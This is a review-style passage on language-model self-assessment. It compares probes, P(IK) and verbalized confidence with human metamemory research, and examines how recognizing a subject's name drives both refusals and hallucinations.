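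Some measures of the question need no training labels. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several that take a single pass over the question, such as the probability of its least likely token. Ji and colleagues tried a related measure, perplexity, which is high when a text is unexpected to the model. They used labeled examples only to choose a cut-off. Its predictions were 92% accurate for turning data into text but 50% accurate for translation, so the model does not always fail at unusual requests.

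Recent work has extended question-only probes to tasks that require more reasoning. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that simple probes can predict success in mathematics and programming before the model writes anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses the hidden state at the end of a programming task to predict whether the model's first attempt will pass its tests. The length of the task description alone predicts this better than chance, so the study also trains a probe on hidden states with the linear effect of length removed, and compares it with a predictor that uses only length.

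Such controls can change the conclusion. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to write conclusions that followed from given premises. Beyond the data used to train the predictors, four simple features of difficulty, including the number of premises and the prompt's length, predicted success better than every probe of the hidden state before the answer. The probes may still have found real information about the model, but their accuracy does not show that they did.

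How well a question's wording predicts whether a model will answer correctly depends on the subject. *HARISSA* (2026) trained a classifier on question text alone and reported an AUROC of 0.74 for a set of difficult reasoning tasks but only 0.53 for medical exam questions. This is probably because the wording of a reasoning problem often shows how hard it is, while the wording of a medical question gives little sign of whether the model has learned the fact needed to answer it.

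### Asking the model whether it knows

Probes require labeled examples and access to hidden states, which users of commercial models don't have. These users can still ask the model whether it knows the answer. Ji and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B, "Are you capable of providing an accurate response to the query given above?", allowing only a yes or no reply. It answered yes for about 99% of the requests it could handle, but it was overconfident and tended to answer yes for those it couldn't handle too. Adding examples to the prompt helped only slightly.

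Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller test on trivia in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked each model a question in one conversation and asked whether it knew the answer in a separate one, so the model could not base its yes or no on an answer it had already written. The last three columns below show how often each model said yes to questions it answered correctly, how often it said yes to questions it got wrong, and d′, a measure of how well its yes or no distinguished between the two. The two yes rates are calculated from the published results.

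| Model | Accuracy | Yes or no matched the result | Yes when right | Yes when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 61.7% | 48% | 24% | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5% | 52.8% | 20% | 19% | 0.04 |

Gemini's yes-or-no predictions of whether it would answer correctly matched its later performance 90.7% of the time. It answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have matched more often by predicting yes every time. The same is true of GPT 5.2 and Claude. A model gets a high agreement rate mostly by usually being right and usually saying yes.

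The d′ measure corrects for a general tendency to say yes. It converts both yes rates into positions on a normal curve and subtracts the second position from the first. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. For GPT 5.2, the positions are 1.676 and 0.734, so d′ is 0.94. A model whose yes or no carried no information about its success would score 0, and Park and colleagues treat about 1 as moderate and 2.5 or more as nearly perfect. The best commercial models were moderately good at predicting their success, and Gemma was close to guessing.

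These models often answer a question correctly after saying they don't know the answer. When Claude said it didn't know, it still answered correctly 82% of the time, compared with 96% when it said it knew. Software that looked up every fact Claude claimed not to know would mostly look up facts Claude could have supplied, and would still miss about half of Claude's errors.

A single "yes" or "no" also leaves out some of the available information, so Park and colleagues calculated a graded score from the probabilities of the two words, as Wang and Stengel-Eskin did for P(True). Its AUROC was 0.60 for Qwen2.5 3B and 0.71 for Qwen2.5 14B. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes reached between 0.73 and 0.83 on trivia with other models, but they had the advantage of training on labeled examples. When Park and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen models to give better yes-or-no reports, the AUROC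 of the graded score rose to about 0.75.

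## How people judge what they know

Park and colleagues ask a model for an answer and separately ask whether it knows the answer. They adapted this test from research on human memory. Psychologists use the term "metamemory" for people's judgements about their own memory. It is part of metacognition, which covers judgements about all of one's own thinking. Psychologists' experiments show that people can be fairly accurate about what they know without any direct view of what their memory contains.

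### The feeling of knowing

People who cannot recall a name often still feel that they know it. In *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, Hart (1965) described two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, that tested whether this feeling is accurate. He asked factual questions and, when people could not recall an answer, asked whether they felt they knew it well enough to recognize it. He then gave them a multiple-choice test. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) give the example of a multiple-choice question about the largest planet in the solar system, with the options Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

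Many studies have found that people recognize more of the answers they felt they knew than of those they felt they didn't know. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, concludes that these feelings usually predict recognition better than chance but far from perfectly.

In 1990, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided metamemory into monitoring and control. Monitoring is judging the state of one's memory, and control is acting on that judgement, for example by searching longer or giving up. In the 1984 experiments, people with a stronger feeling of knowing searched longer before giving up. When they gave a wrong answer instead, the relationship disappeared or reversed.

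Research on self-assessment in language models mostly measures monitoring. If software looks up a fact whenever P(IK) is low, the control comes from the software rather than the model. Control could also fail in a model that monitors well, if it gives an answer even though its hidden states indicate that the answer is doubtful.

### Direct access or familiarity

Hart thought that the feeling came from an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory. Koriat compares this monitor to a computer's directory, which shows whether a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned. It would also explain how people can tell almost at once that they do not know something, which should take longer if they had to search their whole memory first. Paul Kolers and Sandra Palef described this ability in "Knowing not" (1976).

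People may quickly judge that they don't know an answer because the question is unfamiliar, which would not require a mental directory of answers. On this account, called cue familiarity, the feeling of knowing comes from recognizing the words of the question rather than from detecting the answer.

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, gave people arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, repeating some of them many times. People had 850 milliseconds to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or work it out. If they chose to retrieve it, they had 1.4 seconds to begin their answer. Otherwise, they had 20 seconds. Their decisions were usually right, but how often they had seen the parts of a problem predicted those decisions better than whether they knew the answer. When two familiar numbers appeared with a different operation, people were just as likely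 to think they knew the answer as they were with the original problem.

One objection is that people mistook the changed problem for the original and began to recall the original's answer, so the feeling of knowing still came from an answer, though the wrong one. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, tried to rule this out by showing some problems often but letting people answer them only about twice in every seven appearances. Otherwise, the screen went blank as soon as they chose between retrieving and calculating. People rarely knew the answers to these problems. Yet after the same total time looking at a problem, they chose to retrieve its answer about as often as they did for problems they always answered. Seeing a question repeatedly can therefore create a feeling of knowing even when people have had little chance to learn the answer.

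Janet Metcalfe and colleagues found a similar effect with word pairs in 1993. People who saw the first word of a pair twice felt more strongly that they knew its partner, even when the word appeared with a different partner the second time, which made the original partner harder to recall.

The feeling also arises quickly. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the arithmetic test while recording electrical activity from the scalp. The recordings already differed 180 to 280 milliseconds after a problem appeared, depending on whether people went on to retrieve the answer correctly or chose to calculate it. Paynter and colleagues also note that the term "feeling of knowing" can cause confusion, because Hart used it for a judgement made after recall had failed, whereas Reder used it for a quick judgement made before any attempt at recall.

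### What comes to mind

Searching their memory gives people clues about whether they know an answer. According to Koriat's accessibility account, the feeling of knowing depends on how much information comes to mind and how easily, whether or not that information is correct.

In his first experiment, 30 students saw a string of four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second. They then named the colours of words for 18 seconds, which kept them from rehearsing the letters. Next they reported as many letters as they could, without having to guess, and rated from 0 to 100 their chance of recognizing the full string. Finally, they had to pick the string out of eight options.

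| Letters reported | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average feeling-of-knowing rating | 17.9 | 20.8 | 40.1 | 63.7 | 87.6 |
| Strings recognized (%) | 11.6 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 69.7 | 90.0 |

Wrong letters raised the ratings too. When Koriat compared trials with the same number of correct letters, ratings were higher with more wrong letters in 19 of 20 comparisons, but recognition was lower in 15 of 19. In two trials, students reported four wrong letters, which were the entire string from the previous trial, and gave ratings that averaged 90.

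The ratings nevertheless predicted recognition well, because 88.8% of the letters that students reported were correct. Suppose a person says "I know" whenever any answer comes to mind, and that this happens for 50 out of 100 questions. If 45 of those answers are right, the person judges correctly on 95 questions (the 45 right answers and the 50 blanks). If only 20 are right, the same method gives correct judgments on only 70 questions, because the answers that come to mind are less reliable.

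On this account, the feeling should mislead people when a question tends to bring a wrong answer to mind. Koriat had found this in a 1976 study in which people matched pairs of opposites in English with pairs in unfamiliar languages. People were more confident in correct matches on items that most people got right, but more confident in incorrect matches on items that most people got wrong.

Familiarity and accessibility can both contribute to a person's judgment of whether they know an answer. Koriat allows that familiar terms may matter more for the first impression, before much has come to mind. Neither account requires direct access to the missing answer.

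### Agreement with oneself

In 2012, Koriat proposed a related account of confidence in an answer that a person has already chosen. As Steyvers and Peters (2025) describe the account in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, this confidence arises from the consistency of the candidate answers a person generates internally.

Suppose someone is choosing between Sydney and Canberra as the capital of Australia. They consider five clues, each of which has an 80% chance of favouring Sydney, and go with the majority. They will choose Sydney about 94% of the time, and an average of 83% of the clues will support that choice. When they choose Canberra, an average of only 62% of the clues will support it. If their confidence rises with the share of clues supporting their choice, they will be less confident when they correctly choose Canberra than when they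 wrongly choose Sydney.

Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian found in 2021 that people's confidence in visual judgements followed their accuracy less closely than their self-consistency, which is the chance that they would give the same answer again. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, compare this with their finding that confidence trained into language models follows output consistency on unfamiliar subjects. They note that self-consistency, unlike output consistency, depends on which answer is given. If a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, its self-consistency is 0.7 when it answers A and 0.3 when it answers B, but its output consistency is the same in both cases.

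### Sensitivity and bias

Psychologists also distinguish metacognitive sensitivity from bias. Sensitivity is their term for discrimination, which is how well a person's confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Bias is a general tendency to give high or low ratings. Adding ten points to every rating changes a person's bias but not their sensitivity.

Sensitivity is also hard to compare because most measures of it, including the AUROC, depend partly on how well someone performs the task. Suppose two people each have to say which of two lights is brighter, and the difference is large for one person but barely visible for the other. The first person will make better choices and will also have better evidence for judging each choice. That person's AUROC will be higher even if both are equally good at assessing themselves.

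Researchers designed meta-d′ to separate how well people judge their own answers from how well they do the task. Ordinary d′ measures how well a person can tell two kinds of stimulus apart. To find meta-d′, researchers take the person's confidence ratings and calculate the d′ at which an ideal observer would produce them. An ideal observer's ratings use all the evidence behind each choice. If a person has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1, their confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.

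The d′ that Park and colleagues reported for language models is a different measure. It does not correct for differences in accuracy, so the nearly equal values for GPT 5.2 and the more accurate Claude Sonnet 4.5 don't prove that the two models are equally good at judging what they know. Substituting meta-d′ would not be easy, because the standard version is for tasks with two possible responses rather than open trivia questions.

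### Which measurements correspond

Most measurements of self-assessment in language models have a rough human counterpart.

| In people | In language models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement before searching memory | P(IK), or asking whether the model knows | A trained P(IK) predictor has learned from many marked answers |
| Feeling of knowing after failed recall | No close match in the usual tests | Models seldom leave a blank |
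| Confidence in an answer just given | P(True) and verbalized confidence | The model reads its answer back as text |
| Self-consistency | Agreement across samples | Researchers generate and count the answers from outside |

Steyvers and Peters class P(True) and agreement as implicit measures because researchers infer the model's confidence instead of having the model state it. They compare these measures to experiments in which rats show confidence in a choice by waiting longer for a reward. They consider stated confidence the true test of metacognition in a model, but they report that confidence calculated from token probabilities usually tracks accuracy more closely than stated confidence does.

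Koriat's account is harder to apply to language models, because it depends partly on people failing to recall anything. A language model almost always produces an answer, so the rule "say yes if anything comes to mind" would give yes to nearly every question. A better counterpart is how strongly the model favours one answer. Answers that come to people quickly are more likely to be right, but speed is a poor guide for a standard language model, which runs through the same layers for every token whether or not it knows the answer.

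Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a test based on Koriat's idea in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to maths problems, then showed it longer and longer portions of each solution and asked whether it could solve the problem correctly. As the model saw more of a solution, its probability of answering "yes" moved towards 1 for some problems and towards 0 for others.

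So the model became more certain, but the test did not measure whether it became more accurate, because the researchers compared these probabilities only with its final yes or no. The result also differs from Koriat's, in which more letters generally made people feel that they knew the string, whereas more text made the model surer of failure on some problems. Unlike a few remembered consonants, a partial solution can show that an approach isn't working.

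Fu and colleagues also looked for the layers where the judgement forms. They corrupted the name of a question's subject, which disturbed the model's yes-or-no judgement, then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time to see which layers repaired the judgement. Restoring layers about two-thirds of the way through the Qwen models had the strongest effect. Earlier work by others had placed the recall of facts about one-third of the way through.

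If that order is right, the judgement could draw on the results of recall, as in Koriat's account, rather than precede it, as in Reder's. But the two figures come from separate studies, and later layers may matter only because they help produce the word "yes" or "no".

### People and chatbots on the same tasks

Trent Cash and three colleagues gave people and four chatbots the same tasks in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (2025). The tasks included trivia questions, predictions of American football results and Academy Award winners, and a game of identifying hand-drawn sketches. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that both the people and the chatbots tended to expect better scores than they got.

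People and chatbots differed when they estimated their scores afterwards. Cash says that people who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically estimate about 16 afterwards. The chatbots did not lower their estimates in this way and, if anything, became more overconfident. On average, Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 drawings in the sketch game, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40.

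People are not always overconfident, however. In an earlier report on the project, Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024) found that people were slightly underconfident about their football predictions and that ChatGPT's average confidence was close to its accuracy. Both people and ChatGPT were poor at telling which of their predictions would be right.

The 2025 study found people and chatbots about equal in sensitivity. Steyvers and Peters caution that it used the AUROC without controlling for differences in accuracy, so it may not have compared people's and chatbots' self-assessment fairly.

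The missing correction is probably not a fixed limit of language models. Cash and colleagues collected their data over two years, and some of the chatbots they tested are now old. GPT-5.4 gave more realistic percentages after working on Kale's logic puzzles, although Kale asked about one puzzle at a time, while Cash and colleagues asked for a total score on a whole task.

Training also seems to affect people and models differently. According to Steyvers and Peters, practice mostly improves people's calibration, and there is no evidence that it improves their sensitivity. Language models can improve in both with further training, but the gains in sensitivity carry over only partly to other subject areas.

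### What models do not remember

People can base an estimate on their past results. Someone who has lost most geography quizzes has reason to doubt their next answer about a capital city. Answering questions does not change a language model's parameters, so it has no record of its earlier results unless they appear in the conversation or in a separate memory. Daniel Oppenheimer, one of Cash's coauthors, suggested to Bittel that a chatbot might do better with thousands or millions of trials. P(IK) training provides something like this, although the model learns to make a forecast rather than to remember any particular attempt.

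People may also remember where and when they learned a fact. Park and colleagues point out that this helps people judge how reliable the fact is, and suggest that models may need better memory systems to match human metacognition. A model's parameters store facts without a dated record of how the model learned them.

Training a model on new facts may make it worse at judging what it knows. Fu and colleagues trained seven models on factual questions, which raised the accuracy of all seven but lowered the AUROC of their yes-or-no judgements in six. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while its AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519. Further training on the judgements raised its AUROC to 0.790 and kept almost all of the accuracy gain.

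Training on answers may have damaged the models' yes-or-no judgement in general, so the result does not establish that they failed to detect what they had learned. In a second test, on Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC also fell from 0.688 to 0.519 on trivia questions that were not part of the new training. A model can still contain information about new knowledge, since the probe that Gottesman and Geva built gave higher scores to subjects that a model had just studied.

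Park and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to judge whether it knows newly acquired facts. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of a set of questions about invented events, which raised its accuracy on them from 1% to 52%. Its yes-or-no judgements of whether it knew the answers remained poor, with a d′ of 0.20. They then trained it to judge its own knowledge, using only ordinary trivia, and its d′ for the invented events rose to 0.65. Because the events were fictional, they concluded that the model was using its new knowledge rather than relying on familiar words.

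Familiarity could still explain the result. The model had trained on half of the questions and could answer about half of them, so judging yes for every question it had seen before might have worked well. A control like the one Schunn and colleagues used would help settle this. The model would see some questions many times without their answers. If its judgements depend on knowledge, they should still be no for those questions.

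## Familiarity with the subject of a question

A language model might wrongly judge that it knows the answer to a question because it recognizes the person, place or thing the question is about. People sometimes make the same mistake when a question is familiar. Familiarity here means recognizing the subject of a question, as distinct from recalling the fact it asks for.

A model that is familiar with the subject of a question usually knows the answer, because a model that has read a lot about someone has also read many facts about them. But it can be familiar with a famous person and still not know an obscure fact about them. Almost any model can recall that Michael Jordan played basketball, but it probably cannot recall the name of his first teacher. A model that relied on recognizing Jordan would wrongly judge that it knew the teacher's name as well.

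### Recognizing a name and knowing the facts

A question about a single fact cannot measure familiarity. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) notes that a model may recognize someone through one fact and still fail a question about a different one, so the study uses one open question about each person and gives credit for any specific fact.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured recognition and factual accuracy on the same names. Brzezinka asked four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, "Who is this?" about 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. He trained a probe to separate famous names from invented ones using the hidden state at the end of each question. He also sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had another model mark them.

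| Model size (parameters) | Famous or invented name: AUROC of the probe | Athletes with all five answers fully correct | Athletes with all five answers correct on the main facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Even in the smallest model, the probe could use the hidden states to separate famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but the model could not give five fully correct answers about any of the athletes. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The stricter marking also failed some answers only because a length limit had cut them off, so it makes the models look somewhat worse than they were.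 The probe separated famous athletes from real but obscure ones just as well, so odd spellings among the invented names do not explain its success.

Models recognize a subject before they know facts about it, probably because they have to read about each fact often enough to learn it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that models' knowledge of names rose much faster with a subject's prominence than their knowledge of founding years did. Models also gave wrong answers to 37–47% of the questions about years, compared with under 1% of those about capital cities. A model that doesn't know a year can always produce a plausible four-digit number.

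### Popularity and accuracy

Researchers first estimated familiarity from outside the model, using the popularity of a question's subject. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built the PopQA dataset by turning 14,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, into questions. The facts were of 16 types, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. They used the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page as a rough measure of how often people write about it, because the training text of models such as GPT-3 was not public.

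For almost every type of fact, models answered more questions correctly when the subject was popular. The correlation between the logarithm of the subject's page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model and about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, GPT-3 got 19% right and a model with 6 billion parameters got 15%, so size helped little with obscure subjects.

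A model can also be right about a subject it does not recognize. Accuracy on questions that asked for a subject's country was high regardless of the subject's popularity, because names often indicate the country. A model that has learned nothing about a Polish village can guess the country from the spelling of its name. When a type of question has few possible answers, models often give the most common one, such as red when asked for a colour.

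Mallen and colleagues had their software look up a passage for the model only when the subject's popularity, measured by page views, fell below a threshold. This improved performance on PopQA by up to 10% and roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3. Checking popularity works like a prospective judgement of whether the model knows the answer, but the software makes that judgement without querying the model.

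Popularity still affects newer models, though not all in the same way. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided subjects into three levels of popularity by the number of statements Wikidata has about them. GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the reference facts about the least popular subjects and 39% about the most popular. But between 75% and 79% of its statements were correct at every level, as one would expect if the model says less about subjects it knows less about. Llama 4 Scout recalled less than 9% of the facts at every level.

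A model that often answers questions about rare subjects incorrectly may still have learned the facts. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had stored facts about rare subjects almost as often as facts about popular ones, with a gap of a few percentage points. The gap in recalling those facts without step-by-step reasoning was much larger, often above 25%.

### Features for known and unknown subjects

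Familiarity differs from popularity because it depends on what a particular model has learned. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to look for signs of familiarity in hidden states.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few parts from a large dictionary. Each part, called a feature, has a fixed direction d, which is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. For a hidden state x, the network computes a strength a for every feature, and x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b, where b is a constant. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder trains without labels. Training penalizes the reconstruction error and the number of features with a strength above zero. Most strengths are therefore zero for any one token, and the few active features often correspond to something a person can name.

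The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about each one. They labeled a subject known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. These labels therefore do not separate recognizing a subject from recalling facts about it.

They then recorded how often each feature was active at the last token of a name. To find features for known subjects, they scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. For example, a feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. For unknown subjects, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, so a feature that worked only for players would rank low. The best features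 were in the middle layers. In the model with 2 billion parameters, scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

One feature in this model was active on "Michael Jordan", the film "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The real and altered names share words such as "Michael" and "Submarine", so the features must respond to more than those words. The features for unknown subjects were also more active on songs released after the models' training data ended.

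To test whether these features affect what the model does, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state at the name and at the end of the question. The chat version of the smaller Gemma model normally declined to answer some of 100 questions about unknown subjects. When they added the direction for unknown subjects, it declined almost all of them, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. When they removed this direction from the model's weights, it declined far fewer of the 100 questions.

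Adding the direction for known subjects made the model slightly less likely to decline to answer. In one case it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The added direction was large, about twice as long as the hidden state. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers found these features in a model that had only been pretrained, but the same directions also affected refusals in the chat version. The model therefore seems to learn to recognize subjects during pretraining, and post-training then connects this recognition to refusing to answer.

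Recognition also affects recall. When Gemma 2 answers a factual question, its early layers combine the parts of the subject's name at the name's last token. Later, attention heads, which move information between tokens, extract facts from that token and carry them to where the answer begins. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the direction for unknown subjects reduced their attention to a known name, while adding the direction for known subjects increased it. So when a model does not recognize a name, it is more likely to decline and has less information to answer with.

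The same directions had less effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a particular subject, the model leaned towards yes even for unknown subjects, and adding the directions shifted its answers only slightly in the expected way.

### A refusal that recognition switches off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how recognizing the subject of a question can stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from declining to answer. They used features much like those from a sparse autoencoder and graphed how these strengthened or weakened one another as the model produced a particular answer.

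When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". The name was unfamiliar to it, so it made a plausible guess. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model replied that it was sorry but could not find a record of an athlete with that name.

The graphs suggest that the chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. An unfamiliar name strengthens these features. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan instead activates "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known" features for Batkin, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they weakened the "known answer" features for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

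This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a person but does not know the fact requested. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers substantially weakened these features, the model declined to name a paper. Some hallucinations may therefore begin when a model correctly recognizes a subject.

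These results come from a handful of prompts and show only part of the mechanism. Activating the features for unknown names did not by itself make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes that altered its answers were large compared with the features' normal strength.

A model can also recognize whether a subject is familiar without using that information to decide when to decline. The probes on the Bielik models separated familiar from unfamiliar names almost perfectly, but Brzezinka found only two refusals and one hedged reply among 2,520 answers about athletes. Two-thirds of those answers were about obscure or invented people.

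Researchers cannot inspect the hidden states of newer commercial models, but they can test how these models respond to names. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models recognized 93–99% of 995 public figures, but also claimed to know a specific person for 5–20% of made-up names. Some of those claims may have been true, because the researchers excluded only names that belonged to notable people. When a celebrity's name had one small spelling change, the models still linked it to that celebrity in 66–95% of cases, so a misspelling like "Michael Joordan" might not make a name unfamiliar to them.

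Wang and Song then gave the models short texts and asked for each person's occupation, using only what the text stated or clearly implied. In one text, Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden, so the correct response was that her occupation could not be determined. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's real occupation for about 17% of the famous names but never gave an occupation for the made-up ones. The other two models always responded correctly. Recognizing a name can therefore still lead a recent model to answer when it should say that it cannot determine the answer, but it is unclear from this test whether the cause is a mechanism like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

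### Errors that look like knowledge

The Karpathy example raises the possibility that a model's internal signs of knowing reflect only familiarity, not whether a particular answer is right. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related idea. They argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on something it has learned, which it can do whether its answer is right or wrong.

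Researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete about 12,300 factual statements, then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the name of the statement's subject. To measure this, they blocked the model's attention to the name and recorded how much the probabilities of its possible answers changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

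For example, a model would make an associated error if it said that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it had learned a strong link between him and the city. If it knew nothing about a woman named Brenda Johnston and guessed that she was born in Portland, the error would be unassociated.

The table shows how well five signals separated Llama's correct answers from each type of error, measured by AUROC. The first three are probes trained on labelled examples.

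| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five signals detected unassociated errors well but were much worse at detecting associated ones. Training Llama to decline questions produced a similar difference. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that had led to such errors. It declined only 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as its 29.5% rate on questions it had answered correctly. When it was trained on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of new questions that had led to them.

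Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the errors. They labelled an error as associated when it depended strongly on attention to the name, so a detector based on that attention will confuse it with correct recall. They acknowledge this, and also tested interventions that they had not used to assign the labels. Disturbing the hidden states at the name and at the last token affected correct answers and associated errors similarly, but had less effect on unassociated errors.

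The detection results are strong evidence that these hidden states contain no general sign of truth that works equally well for every kind of error, but they do not rule out a weaker sign. For associated errors, page views did no better than guessing, while the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.69 in Llama and 0.63 in Mistral. The hidden states therefore contained some information about correctness that the subject's popularity did not provide.

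Associated errors are also a minority of mistakes, even on popular subjects. In the most popular of three groups of subjects, 52% of Llama's answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. In the least popular group, 94% were unassociated errors. A detector that finds only unassociated errors could still catch many mistakes about popular subjects. It might do worse on those mistakes than the table suggests, because most unassociated errors involve less popular subjects.

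### What popularity leaves unexplained

A model's internal signs of knowing seem to reflect more than how popular a subject is. In the study of Arab culture by Aijaz and colleagues, probes that read the hidden state before the answer separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of 0.89–0.95, while popularity alone, measured by page views, reached at most 0.60.

This rules out popularity, as measured by page views, as the explanation for the probes' success on those facts. The probes might still have succeeded by detecting which subjects were familiar to each model, because the number of people who look up a subject may differ from how much a model has learned about it.

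Page views were also much more informative in the other study, where they separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87. One likely reason is that the Arab culture dataset consists mostly of facts the models do not know. Every model failed to learn most of the facts even in the dataset's most popular tenth, so there was less variation in the models' knowledge for popularity to predict.

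A better test would include only subjects the model recognizes and check whether the model's hidden states distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on text about uncertain or undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. But their test included known and unknown subjects, so familiarity could account for some of that score.

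Brzezinka trained probes on the 42 famous athletes alone. In the largest Bielik model, a probe separated the athletes for whom all five of the model's answers were correct from the others with an AUROC of 0.93. But the model gave wrong answers about only nine athletes, and choosing the best of many layers can produce a high score by luck. The same procedure reached 0.74 with randomly shuffled labels.

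Results for the 7-billion-parameter model depended on how strictly the answers were marked. When all five answers had to be correct, the probe scored 0.71, below the 0.82 it reached with shuffled labels. When one answer could be wrong, it scored 0.90, compared with 0.73 for shuffled labels. There were too few athletes to establish whether the models had a reliable internal sign of correctness beyond familiarity.

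## Self-knowledge or knowledge of which questions are hard

Even a reliable internal sign of correctness would not prove that a model knows something about itself. Language models tend to fail on the same questions, so a probe that had learned only to recognize hard questions would predict one model's failures well and most other models' failures too. Kadavath and colleagues raised this doubt about P(IK) in 2022, and several studies since 2025 have tried to measure how much apparent self-knowledge can be explained by recognizing hard questions.

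### The sceptical argument

Sceptics compare a model's forecasts of its own success with those of an outsider, meaning another system that sees the question but not the model's hidden states. The outsider may also learn from a record of which earlier questions the model got right. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a model has self-knowledge, it should predict its own success better than an outsider can.
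2. Outsiders predict the model's success just as well.
3. The model's predictions therefore rest on information about the question, not about itself.

It is reasonable to expect a model's own hidden states to predict whether it knows an answer better than another model's do, because models of similar ability know different facts. If Llama has learned where a singer was born and Qwen has not, Llama's hidden states may contain a sign that it can recall the birthplace. Qwen's hidden states could show that the singer is famous, but not what Llama has learned. Researchers use the term "privileged knowledge" for information that is in a model's own hidden states and that an outside observer cannot get.

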